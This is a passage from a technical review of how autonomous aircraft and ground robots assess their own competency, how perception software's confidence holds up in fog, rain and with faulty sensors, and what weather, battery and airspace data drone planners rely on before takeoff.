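Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied this method to a small fixed-wing drone. In simulation, the drone had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of the six targets as possible, while saving battery and staying off the ground. They ran 25 missions in still air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres per second. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

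| Outcome | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to the first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The invented drone above visits the same average number of targets as this one, with nearly the same spread. A supervisor who asked whether the drone would finish with at least 40% of its battery would be given "very good" confidence in still air and "very bad" in wind. For visiting at least three targets, confidence was "very good" in still air and "fair" in wind. For reaching the first target within 20 seconds, it was "very good" in both conditions, even though arrival times varied twice as much in wind. Some flights in wind reached their first target sooner than flights in still air, and others reached it only in the last few seconds.

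The labels can suggest more certainty than the simulated results support. Conlon and colleagues describe "very good" as high certainty of success. If the remaining charge followed a bell curve with the published average and spread, about 70% of the flights in still air would meet the battery target of finishing with at least 40% charge. The score would still be about 0.6, which matches the published label of "very good", because the many flights that finish well above 40% outweigh the roughly three in ten that fall short.

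A score of 1 doesn't prove that failure is impossible either. A drone with an 11% chance of visiting fewer than three targets would still complete 25 simulated missions without a failure about one time in 20. More runs would reduce this uncertainty but take longer to simulate.

The study did not test what happens when the forecast is wrong, but its figures allow an estimate. If the software assumed still air and the drone flew in wind, the supervisor would read "very good" for finishing with 40% of the battery left, but only about 29% of flights would do so under the same bell-curve assumption. The report for three targets would be a perfect 1, although the invented distribution gives a 55% chance. The report on reaching the first target within 20 seconds would do less harm, because its label is the same in both conditions. The software would have calculated correctly, and a thousand more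 runs in still air would not have changed the verdicts much.

The experiment is good evidence that the score responds to wind when the simulator contains the right wind, but much weaker evidence about a drone in real weather. The wind was constant, the same everywhere and available to the drone. The air temperature stayed at about 15 °C, and there were no airspace restrictions or sensor faults. The simulated missions (rollouts) also came from the same simulator that stood in for the real world, and no separate flights tested the predictions.

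A wrong forecast would matter less if the drone could update its score in the air, but simulating the 25 missions took 46.7 seconds on a laptop, while the rest of the calculation took half a thousandth of a second. On a 60-second mission, an update that began at launch would arrive with 13 seconds left. Longer missions also take longer to simulate. If the time grows in proportion to the length of the mission, 25 simulations of an hour-long flight would take the same laptop about 47 minutes. Conlon and colleagues point out that a ground robot can stop and wait for the result, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. They mention a technique for reusing old simulations, but no one had applied it directly to aircraft, and a change in the weather could make the old simulations useless.

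### When a robot has learned its model

The drone in this study uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine improves its decisions through trial and error. Its planner uses a neural network to predict the drone's next state from its current state and controls. Conlon and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random control movements. Every second, the planner uses the network to test many control sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward and carries out only its first step.

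The network's inputs include wind, battery level, air temperature and payload weight, but the simulated battery drains according to thrust and time alone. The network therefore could not have learned that cold weakens a battery, no matter how many flights it trained on. Seeing temperature among the inputs would wrongly reassure an auditor who was checking for omitted factors.

Learned systems are also harder to assess. Earlier versions of the calculation assumed that designers could write down the probability of each next state and that the robot followed a fixed policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. This drone instead replans every second, so an assessment has to simulate the planning as well as the flying.

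One way to test such assessments is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. If the invented drone reported a 100% chance of reaching at least three targets on windy days and succeeded 55% of the time, its Brier score would be 0.45. If it reported 55%, it would score about 0.25. The score measures how accurate the predictions are, not how well the machine performs, so a truck that is always caught and always predicts a 0% chance of success gets a perfect 0. Israelsen and colleagues cite work that applied the Brier score to robots with learned models, using a version of outcome assessment based only on the odds of success.

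The Brier score covers only part of what an evaluator needs. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on machines that are aware of their own competency, and asked teams to measure four properties:

- *coverage*, whether the assessment captures everything that influences competency;
- *correctness*, whether the effect of each influence is known;
- *fidelity*, whether the predicted level of competency is accurate;
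- *reliability*, whether the machine maintains the level it has stated.

The Brier score measures fidelity only under the conditions tested. A drone could get an excellent score over thousands of flights in still air whether or not its assessment accounts for wind.

Other methods use experience more directly. Guyer and Dietterich adapted conformal prediction to estimate the probability that a robot's total reward will fall within a range the user has chosen, provided that the mix of conditions stays the same. Svegliato, Basich and their colleagues developed robots that learn from experience when to ask for human help. In principle, such a robot could learn to expect trouble its designers never modelled. Israelsen and colleagues object that these methods suit a robot that repeats one task, and are less useful for predicting what it could do on a different one. The robot also has to experience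 a problem before it can learn from it, which is expensive if the problem is a crash.

### Noticing a wrong model during the task

A full simulation takes too long to repeat every second, so *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) combines the slow outcome assessment with a fast check of model quality. Before setting off, the robot simulates its task and stores its predicted position at each moment. It then compares its measured position with the predicted one once a second, and a poor match triggers a new simulation and outcome score.

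The check uses the *surprise index*, the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 10 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 10.5 metres, the index is about 0.62, so the observation is unremarkable. If it is at 8 metres, the index is about 0.05. The robot calculates the index for each quantity its designer has chosen and takes the lowest value as its model quality, which ranges from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match.

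Conlon and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot under three conditions, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. In the first condition, the robot crossed rough ground that its model included. In the second, it crossed the same ground without any information about it. In the third, an unexpected obstacle blocked its path. The laboratory tests used sandbags for the rough ground and a cardboard box for the obstacle. The table shows the average model quality over 20 runs in each condition.

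| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

This comparison is well designed for studying omitted factors because the rough ground was equally difficult whether or not the model included it. The drop from 0.88 to 0.16 therefore reflects the omission. The smaller drop on the real robot, to 0.60, suggests that simulation makes an omission look easier to detect than it is. Sandbags slow a robot a little, whereas the simulated patch halved its intended speed and added random movements.

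In another simulation, the robot met both problems on one trip, and the researchers varied how low model quality had to fall to trigger a new assessment. A more sensitive trigger kept the outcome score more up to date but took more of the robot's time. Each check took 0.003 seconds, while each new assessment took about 46 seconds, even with only 10 simulated runs. Designers would have to choose the setting for each use. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover might need a sensitive trigger, while a food delivery robot might do better with fewer interruptions.

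To measure accuracy in this test, the researchers compared the updated scores with a score that the same simulator recalculated at every step, not with how often the robot reached its goal. This comparison shows whether the trigger fires at useful moments, but it would not reveal an error in the simulator, because the error would affect both scores equally.

The accuracy of a new assessment also depends on the model behind it. In this test, the robot sensed the rough ground and the wall and added them to its model before simulating again, so it didn't need to work out why it had slowed down. A drone in an unmodelled headwind might detect that something was wrong without identifying the wind. Suppose it starts with 100 units of charge and its model predicts that the trip will take 80, but the wind raises this to 112. Halfway, the drone has used 56 units instead of the predicted 40, which triggers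 a new simulation. This starts from the correct remaining charge of 44 units but again assumes still air, so it predicts that the second half will take 40. The drone carries on, although it needs 56. Three-quarters of the way through, it has 16 units left, and even the still-air model predicts that it needs 20. By then it may be too late to turn back. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that model quality indicates when competency may have changed but not how.

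They also demonstrated the complete system ten times with a human supervisor. When the box blocked its path, the real robot stopped, simulated the task again and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box by remote control and handed control back, after which the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not whether other people would use the reports well. Trials with ordinary participants have examined that question.

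*Assumption-alignment tracking*, developed by Cao, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, checks the designers' assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues describe it as a set of yes-or-no tests, run while the robot works, of whether the assumptions essential to its task still hold. A delivery drone might check that the wind is below 8 metres per second, that no flight restriction applies to the rest of the route, and that two independent position sensors agree to within 5 metres. These tests give up-to-date evidence about q, the chance that the assumptions hold, while outcome assessment gives evidence about p, the chance of success if they do.

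Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated robot depends on so many assumptions that testing them all could take more computing power than the task itself. They add that designers cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. A broken assumption may also change the chance of success without determining the outcome, as when the truck sets out with a wrong model of the gang but gets through because the gang's motorcycles break down. Conlon and colleagues similarly criticize methods that monitor a robot's current state, because such methods can detect a problem without predicting whether the task will fail. A drone that landed whenever any test failed would abandon many flights it could have completed.

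These objections are strongest against assumption tracking as a complete method. It would have a clear advantage as a trigger for outcome assessment. If a test shows that the wind is 9 metres per second, the result identifies which value to change before the software simulates the flight again, and the drone in the headwind could turn back at the halfway point or earlier. However, someone has to think of the test beforehand, while the surprise index can respond to a cause that nobody anticipated, as long as it changes one of the quantities on the index's list.

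The difference is clearest for airspace. The surprise index can't detect a new restriction, but a test that reads official notices during the flight could catch the closure over El Paso, though not the ban around unmarked federal vehicles. For weather, the result depends on what the designer chose to monitor. The wheeled robot monitored only its position. A drone that did the same might use more thrust to hold its course and speed in a headwind, and its model quality would stay high while the battery ran down. Monitoring the battery level as well would fix this.

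Neither experiment with the surprise index tested a failing sensor, because the robot received accurate positions throughout, from the simulator or from laboratory cameras. A slow drift in a drone's position sensor would be particularly hard to detect. The autopilot steers to keep the measured position on the planned route, so the measurements keep matching the model's predictions while the drone moves further off course. Comparing two position sensors would reveal the drift, unless the same fault affects both.

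## Tests of perception confidence in bad weather and with faulty sensors

Outside the laboratory, cars and drones must perceive their surroundings with their own cameras, lidar and radar, and weather changes the data from these sensors before any software processes it. Tests of perception software can measure how much accuracy it loses and whether its confidence scores fall accordingly.

### What fog, rain, glare and dirt do to sensor data

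Fog scatters light, so a camera receives less light from a distant object and more from the fog in front of it. Koschmieder's law, which researchers often use to simulate fog, gives the brightness of a pixel as

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β measures how thick the fog is. If β is 0.02, which corresponds to visibility of about 150 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast. A lidar pulse travels to the pedestrian and back, so with the same β about 14% as much light returns as in clear air.

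Fog, rain and snow also reflect some laser pulses straight back to the sensor. This adds false points to the lidar data while the number of real points falls, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026). Possenti and colleagues list many other effects. Wet asphalt absorbs laser light, so parts of the road disappear from the lidar data. Strong sunlight saturates a camera's pixels, condensation blurs its image, and mud or insects on the lens create blind spots. Radar works in the dark and performs well in fog, but water on its cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings can produce ghost targets.

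### Low scores and missing scores

A typical detector calculates a raw number x, called a logit, for each candidate object and converts it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.98. If fog weakens the evidence and the logit drops to 2, the score is still 0.88. The formula doesn't account for how often detections with a logit of 2 are correct in fog. Training fits the scores to the training images, and if those show mostly clear days, the scores may be badly wrong in other weather. The network also can't report a dirty lens, because its outputs cover only the kinds of object it was trained to detect.

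Most systems discard detection boxes with confidence scores below a threshold. A pedestrian in fog might therefore get a high score, a low score that still lets the car slow down as a precaution, or no box at all. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". They tested YOLOv8x, a camera detector, and kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, but the detector still missed 11–18% of the objects.

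Lowering the threshold recovers some of the other misses but adds false detections. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear-day images so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. With that threshold, it missed 28–36% at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

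### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the most common measure of how well scores match results. Researchers sort the boxes into groups by score, compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (boxes in group / all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a detector produces 200 boxes on a set of clear images that contain 200 real objects.

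| Average score | Boxes | Correct boxes | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 points. The detector finds 152 of the 200 objects. If fog halves every number in the "Boxes" and "Correct boxes" columns, the ECE is still 6 points, but the detector finds only 76 objects. The 124 missed objects don't affect the ECE because they have no boxes.

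Boxes with very low scores can also make the ECE look better. If the calculation for the clear images included another 1,800 boxes with an average score of 0.01, and 18 of them were correct, their average score would match their accuracy. The ECE would drop from 6 points to 0.6, although the scores that a car would act on would be no more accurate. ECE figures from studies with different score cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

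### From simulated fog to recorded fog

The easiest way to test a detector in bad weather is to alter clear images. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog of three thicknesses to photographs of city streets, and Rainy Cityscapes adds rain and fog (*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). KITTI-C applies 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data, each at five severities (*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, 2025). The scene is the same in both versions, so any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration.

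*FogDrive* (2026) also uses simulated streets. Its roughly 133,000 frames pair each clear scene with versions in three densities of fog. Adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every density. But the fog models altered only the camera and lidar data, so part of the radar's advantage came from how the simulation was designed.

Recordings of bad weather are more realistic but scarcer. ACDC, which many of the tests below use, has 4,006 images of fog, rain, snow and night, according to *DA-Cal* (2026). DAWN has about a thousand images of fog, rain, snow and sand. Recordings also make it harder to isolate the effect of weather, because the streets, traffic and cameras often differ from those in the clear images.

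Success in simulated fog may not carry over to real fog. Taylor and colleagues cite DA-Detect, a method that adapts a detector to fog and raised its accuracy on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 42.3 out of 100. In their own test on DAWN's real fog, DA-Detect scored 20.4, compared with 21.4 for the other detector they tested. The simulated fog may not be the cause, because DAWN differs from Cityscapes in other ways too, but the result shows that a large gain on one benchmark can disappear on another.

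Simulated lidar data may be more realistic. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines physical formulas with a learned model of rain and snow, and reports strong agreement with real data on several measures of similarity. Similarity alone is weak evidence, since FogDrive found that two standard measures of image quality failed to predict how well detectors worked on images that software had defogged. The lidar study's more persuasive result is that training on the simulated data improved a detector's accuracy.

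### Detection in fog, rain, snow and darkness

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods for classification under changed conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime road images from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them on other clear BDD100K images and, without further training, on a second dataset, ACDC. The table shows the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five. Its second column gives *mean average precision* (mAP), a score out of 100 that combines how many boxes are right with how many objects the detector finds, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

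| Condition | mAP | "Person" boxes that were right | People found | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 68.2 | 75% | 55% | 2.1 |
| Fog | 68.8 | 72% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Rain | 51.7 | 72% | 42% | 1.6 |
| Snow | 51.6 | 81% | 47% | 1.6 |
| Night | 31.7 | 74% | 36% | 1.4 |

At night the detector found 36% of the people, down from 55% in clear daylight, yet its calibration error was the lowest in the table. Its "person" boxes were about as likely to be right as in daylight, but it drew fewer of them relative to the number of people present. A planner relying on these scores would have no warning that the detector was missing almost two-thirds of the people.

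Low-scoring boxes may also partly explain the very low ECE. With a cut-off of 0.001, Taylor and colleagues' detector produced about 153 boxes per image on BDD100K, while the training images that Mahin and colleagues chose from that dataset have about 13 labelled objects each.

The mAP figures also need care because each class counts for a quarter of the average, yet ACDC's night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For cars alone, accuracy fell from 83 to 65. The fog images contain only 23 buses, which the detector recognised better than those in the clear images, and this helped hide the drop in people found. Since ACDC and BDD100K also differ in their streets and cameras, the table doesn't isolate the effect of weather.

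Other detectors had much larger calibration errors. For Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, ECE rose from 20 points on clear images to 28 in rain. For DETR, which uses a transformer, it rose from 44 points to 58 at night. DETR's mAP was only 28 even in clear weather, so its figures may reflect poor training more than a weakness of transformers. But the contrast with YOLO11m means that a result for one detector is weak evidence about another.

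### Scores that engineers corrected in clear weather

Engineers can recalibrate a finished detector by collecting labelled examples and replacing each raw score with the success rate observed at that score. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections still work on degraded data. They trained one detector on the six cameras in nuScenes, a city-driving dataset, and another on its lidar. They tested both on clean nuScenes data and on MultiCorrupt, which applies ten kinds of corruption to the same data at three severities. On clean data, the camera detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 38 and the lidar detector 55. The table shows their calibration errors in points, averaged over several score thresholds.

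| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Fitted to clean data, one curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The correction in the second row still helps on corrupted data, but the remaining error is more than twice as large as on clean data for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. An engineer who had checked the lidar detector only on clean data would expect its scores to be off by about 2 points, but on corrupted data they were off by 7. Using a separate curve for each object class also made a large difference. With a single curve for all ten classes, the camera detector's error on corrupted data was 12.0 points, barely better than with no correction.

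The adjustment in the third row needs no information about the weather. It measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and changes the score accordingly. This made little difference on corrupted data but helped more when the team calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1 points to 3.6. The extra calculation took about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, or 0.6 milliseconds with a simpler method that worked almost as well.

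Another common remedy is to combine several networks, which are expected to disagree when the input is difficult. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that a group of six camera detectors had a calibration error of 9.1 points on clean data, slightly worse than 8.6 for a single detector, and they blame the difficulty of merging boxes in crowded scenes. But *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which involves no boxes, also found that groups of networks improved accuracy without reliably fixing calibration.

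Bad conditions can also make scores too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the chance that each box was real. It was well calibrated on BDD100K, but in DAWN's fog images, about 17% of the boxes it gave a 9% chance were real. Lowering every score in fog would have made this error worse.

### Labelling every pixel

*Semantic segmentation* software labels every pixel of an image as a class such as road, car or person. Each pixel gets a confidence score, so a missed pedestrian counts towards the calibration error as pixels wrongly labelled "road". *Semantic Prism* (2026) tested several segmentation models on 406 ACDC images after training them on Cityscapes, which shows streets in clear weather. It measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true areas as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. The models scored between 46% and 50%, with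 calibration errors of 8.5 to 12.1 points. A more accurate model was not always better calibrated. One with 48.4% overlap had an error of 12.1 points, while another with 46.5% had 10.6.

The same study improved how the software ranks pixels by risk without changing the labels it gives them. In random pairs of one mislabeled and one correctly labeled pixel, the mislabeled pixel had the higher risk 89% of the time before the change and 91% after it. Some confident errors still received a low risk.

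Training on bad weather helps, but performance still varies between conditions. *LiDSeg* (2026) trained its models on ACDC itself and still got its weakest results at night, with an overlap of 55–56%. It suggests that fog, rain and snow weaken all the colours in an image in a similar way, which makes their effects easier to correct.

Much of the work on drones is still about whether they can detect objects at all. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes HazyDet, a benchmark with 383,000 labelled objects in drone images with real or simulated haze. The paper also notes that most systems for detecting other drones have been developed and tested in clear air. A drone sees small objects from above and often through more air than a car does, so calibration results from road scenes may not apply to drones.

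### Blocked, missing and misaligned sensors

Many detectors combine camera and lidar so that one can compensate for the other. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulated a blocked lidar on one such detector. With clean cameras, its mAP dropped from 68.5 to 50.1 as the blockage grew. *MambaFusion* (2026) tested its own detector with one type of sensor removed entirely. The detector kept 85% of its mAP without cameras but only 67% without lidar. Its designers had randomly switched off sensors during training to prepare it for such failures, so an ordinary detector might do worse.

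Losing lidar does more damage because these tests require each object's position in three dimensions, and lidar measures distance directly. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found the same pattern in every model it tested. But *DepthFusion* (2025) lost an average of only 6.7 points of mAP across another benchmark's tests of weather, missing data and misalignment, and less than 3 points in simulated bad weather.

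These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether the confidence scores fell too. A planner can handle a detector that loses a quarter of its accuracy if the scores reflect the loss. Misalignment is a good test of whether they do, because the images stay sharp. *MSC-Bench* (2025) includes misalignment in space and time among its 16 types of corruption, along with crashed cameras, lost frames and some combined failures. Possenti and colleagues' software can inject 94 kinds of fault into recorded data in bursts, and it labels every faulty frame. With those labels, researchers could measure how many frames pass before a monitor raises an alarm.

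### Adding rain and dirt to the error estimate

Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and Sembach proposed in 2019, are separate models that estimate how uncertain a network's output is, and they can take rain and dirt into account. Engineers choose signals that might help predict errors, such as a rain sensor's reading or a measure of dirt on the lens. A decision tree uses these signals to sort labelled test images into groups with different error rates. On the road, the wrapper uses the current signals to select a group and reports that group's error rate, with a margin for the limited number of test images. A separate scope model might check whether the car's GPS position is within the area for which engineers designed the network.

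In an invented example, a traffic-sign reader made 20 errors on 2,000 images in dry daylight and 20 errors on 200 in heavy rain, which gives error rates of 1% and 10%. With a margin that gives 95% confidence, the wrapper would report about 1.5% and 14%. If the GPS check gives a 98% chance that the car is in the right country, a cautious estimate of success in heavy rain is 0.86 × 0.98, or 84%. This is the lower limit pq again, with the weather now included in p.

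The groups can cause abrupt changes in the uncertainty estimate, because a little more rain may move an image from one group to another. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* covers ways to make these changes more gradual. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to several readings of the same object, such as a sign that a car photographs repeatedly as it approaches. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres for every second it waits for more readings.

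A wrapper can account only for the conditions its engineers listed. If frost covers the lens and no signal measures it, the sign reader would still report the 1.5% error rate for dry daylight. The signals can also be unreliable. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone, and their software could not reliably identify fog. A wrapper also cannot provide a score when a detector finds no object, because there is no output to assess.

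### Detecting a dirty or blocked lens

Blockage detection software, such as Tesla's degradation detection, could supply one of these signals or trigger a warning by itself. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that labelling dirt pixel by pixel worked better than classifying whole tiles of the image. They also found that their dataset, WoodScape, had imprecise labels and leakage between its training and test images. Leakage inflates results because a network can do well on test images that closely resemble the ones it trained on.

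Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, test a monitor for fixed surveillance cameras that looks for sudden lighting changes and blockages that wipe out image detail. At one setting, it detected 92.5% of these events and gave false alarms on 2.5% of normal sequences. That is a good result for a test with many faults, but faults are rare in normal use. If the same rates applied to 1,000 drives and the lens was blocked on 10 of them, the monitor would raise about 9 correct alarms and 25 false ones.

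The monitor also raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of other footage. This is encouraging, but a monitor that averaged one false alarm every three hours would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in a test that long. In a fleet that drives 800 hours a day, that rate would produce around 270 false alarms daily. Moving vehicles are harder still, because the scene and lighting change constantly.

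The monitor is designed to detect only a narrow range of events. On a public dataset of tampered cameras, it detected 67% of the events it was meant to cover but only 1.6% of the others. An operator who took the absence of an alert as proof of a clean lens would therefore miss most other kinds of blockage.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

Monitoring the operational design domain is simple for limits such as speed or location. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, in a study of aircraft that use cameras to land, that it is harder for a neural network. Designers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, so they cannot fully specify the domain either. The aircraft's limits may also differ from the range of the training images. A daylight landing in good visibility could meet every written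 limit even if the sun was low, the runway was wet, and no training image showed those two conditions together.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tested a monitor for unreliable perception, assuming that a separate monitor would already detect when the car had left its domain. The results therefore apply only inside that domain. The paper also stresses that a monitor should make the system safer without stopping it unnecessarily.

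*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured the trade-off between catching collisions and raising false alarms for monitors that predict collisions up to three seconds ahead. These monitors do not track weather or the design domain, but the same trade-off applies to any alarm in a moving car. At one false alarm every two minutes, the paper's monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71–84%. That rate would produce 60 false alarms on a half-hour drive, enough for many drivers to switch the monitor off.

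### From single frames to a whole trip

The collision study counted events because a single dangerous situation can set off alarms in many frames in a row. Most of the calibration figures above treat each box or pixel separately, and converting them into the chance of completing a trip requires knowing how the errors cluster.

Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second misses a cyclist in 1% of the 6,000 frames from a ten-minute drive. If the 60 misses are scattered, software that tracks objects from frame to frame can fill in almost all of them. If they are consecutive, while a wet lens blurs the image, a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres without detecting the cyclist. The detector's frame-by-frame accuracy is the same in both cases, and its calibration error could be too. Bad weather makes consecutive misses more likely, because fog or a dirty lens usually lasts much longer than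 one frame.

A vehicle can also drive safely and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated trips with several checkpoints and introduced faults at random times. Without a monitor, 44% of missions succeeded. A monitor that checked the mission's current state had a detection rate of 41%, but the success rate stayed at 44%, presumably because many of its warnings came too late. Another monitor, which predicted only dangers to the vehicle, detected none of the mission faults, since a car can drive past its checkpoint without being in danger.

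## Field data on weather, batteries and airspace in drone planning

Before a drone's cameras have anything to recognise, planning software has usually assessed whether the drone should take off. It has to rely on information available on the ground, such as a forecast, a battery reading and a map.

### What a planner checks before takeoff

The simplest weather check compares the forecast with the limits in the drone's manual. Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Weather constraints on global drone flyability*, applied this kind of check to ten years of hourly weather estimates for the whole world. Their "common" drone has the median limits of the 50 models most often registered for commercial use in the US. It can fly at 0 to 40 °C and in wind of up to 10 metres per second, but not in rain. At the median location it could fly for 5.7 hours a day, 2.0 of them in daylight. A weather-resistant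 delivery drone, which tolerates wind of 14 metres per second and heavy rain, could fly for 20.4 hours, 12.3 of them in daylight.

The global medians include the oceans, where there is more wind and more widespread rain. In the 100 most populous cities, the common drone could fly a median of 64% of the time, ranging from 30% in Singapore to 95% in Alexandria. Over land, rain grounded the common drone a median of 30% of the time, compared with 7% for wind.

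These figures count the hours in which the weather stays within three limits, so they are little help in predicting whether a particular flight would succeed. One manual that Gao and colleagues quote also forbids flight in fog, but fog is not one of their three variables. They also left out icing, which they say would reduce the hours further at high latitudes. They mention another framework, by Roseman and Argrow, that combines the forecast and the drone's specifications with the density of people and buildings. This accounts for the consequences of a crash, although the forecast can still be wrong.

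Planners also check the route. Amazon says its delivery service, Prime Air, builds a detailed model of the operating area before a flight and plots paths around known obstacles such as buildings, bridges and power lines. But a construction crane can go up after Amazon has built the model. Two Prime Air drones hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

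The table sorts the inputs of an imagined delivery planner by how current they are.

| Check | Source of the value | How current it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, rain and temperature | Weather service or nearest station | A forecast, or a recent measurement from somewhere else |
| Battery charge | The drone | Live |
| Energy for the trip | A formula | Depends on the forecast and on stored figures for the drone |
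| Buildings and power lines | A map | Stored, perhaps for months |
| Permanent airspace zones | A map | Stored |
| Temporary restrictions | Official notices | As old as the last download |
| Satellite positioning | The drone's receiver | Live, but only for the launch site |
| Propellers, lens and parcel | The pilot looks at them | Left to the pilot |

If the screen shows only "go", the pilot can't tell which of these values are seconds old and which are months old.

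### Wind at the weather station and wind at the drone

Weather stations usually measure wind 10 metres above the ground, while a delivery drone may fly at 100 metres, where the wind is normally stronger. A common approximation for open, flat country is

wind at height h = wind at 10 m × (h / 10)^(1/7)

A station reading of 8 metres per second then corresponds to about 11 at 100 metres. The common drone has a limit of 10, so it would pass a check based on the station reading even though the wind at 100 metres exceeds its limit. Gao and colleagues avoided this error by using wind estimates for 100 metres, but these came from a global weather model, which is too coarse to include the gusts around individual buildings.

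Distance from the station matters as well as height. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Performance for Weather Information Reports, Data Interfaces* (2023) notes that a measurement at one point generally becomes less representative farther away. Many drones will fly far from any approved station. Autonomy Global's *Weathering the AAM Revolution*, a trade article about a weather company, reports that the FAA has acknowledged that only about 3% of US airspace has approved weather observations within 5 nautical miles.

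Forecasts can fill these gaps, but they also contain errors. *A fast and automated approach for urban CFD simulations* (2025) used forecasts from three services as the starting point for computer simulations of wind in a city, and compared the results with measurements from a weather station. Two of the services, Spain's national weather agency AEMET and the regional service MeteoGalicia, tended to overestimate wind speed. Their wind directions were good, but gusts made speed harder to predict. The comparison was made only at the station's position, at a height of 10 metres, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the simulated wind is higher up or in other streets.

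Overestimating the wind usually errs on the safe side for a return trip. On a one-way flight with a tailwind, however, it makes the plan too optimistic, because the drone gets less help from the wind than forecast.

Coarse forecasts also lose information through rounding. AEMET gives wind direction in steps of 45°, so even an otherwise perfect forecast can be off by up to 22.5°. If the forecast shows a wind of 8 metres per second directly from the side, the drone might face a headwind component of up to 8 × sin 22.5°, or about 3 metres per second.

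The third service, OpenMeteo, corrects its forecasts afterward, so someone who downloads its 9 a.m. forecast later in the day gets a corrected value. This made it useful to the researchers for checking the other two services, but it could mislead an engineer who tests a planner on archived data. The planner would seem more accurate than it was on the day, because the pilot who took off at 9 a.m. had only the uncorrected forecast.

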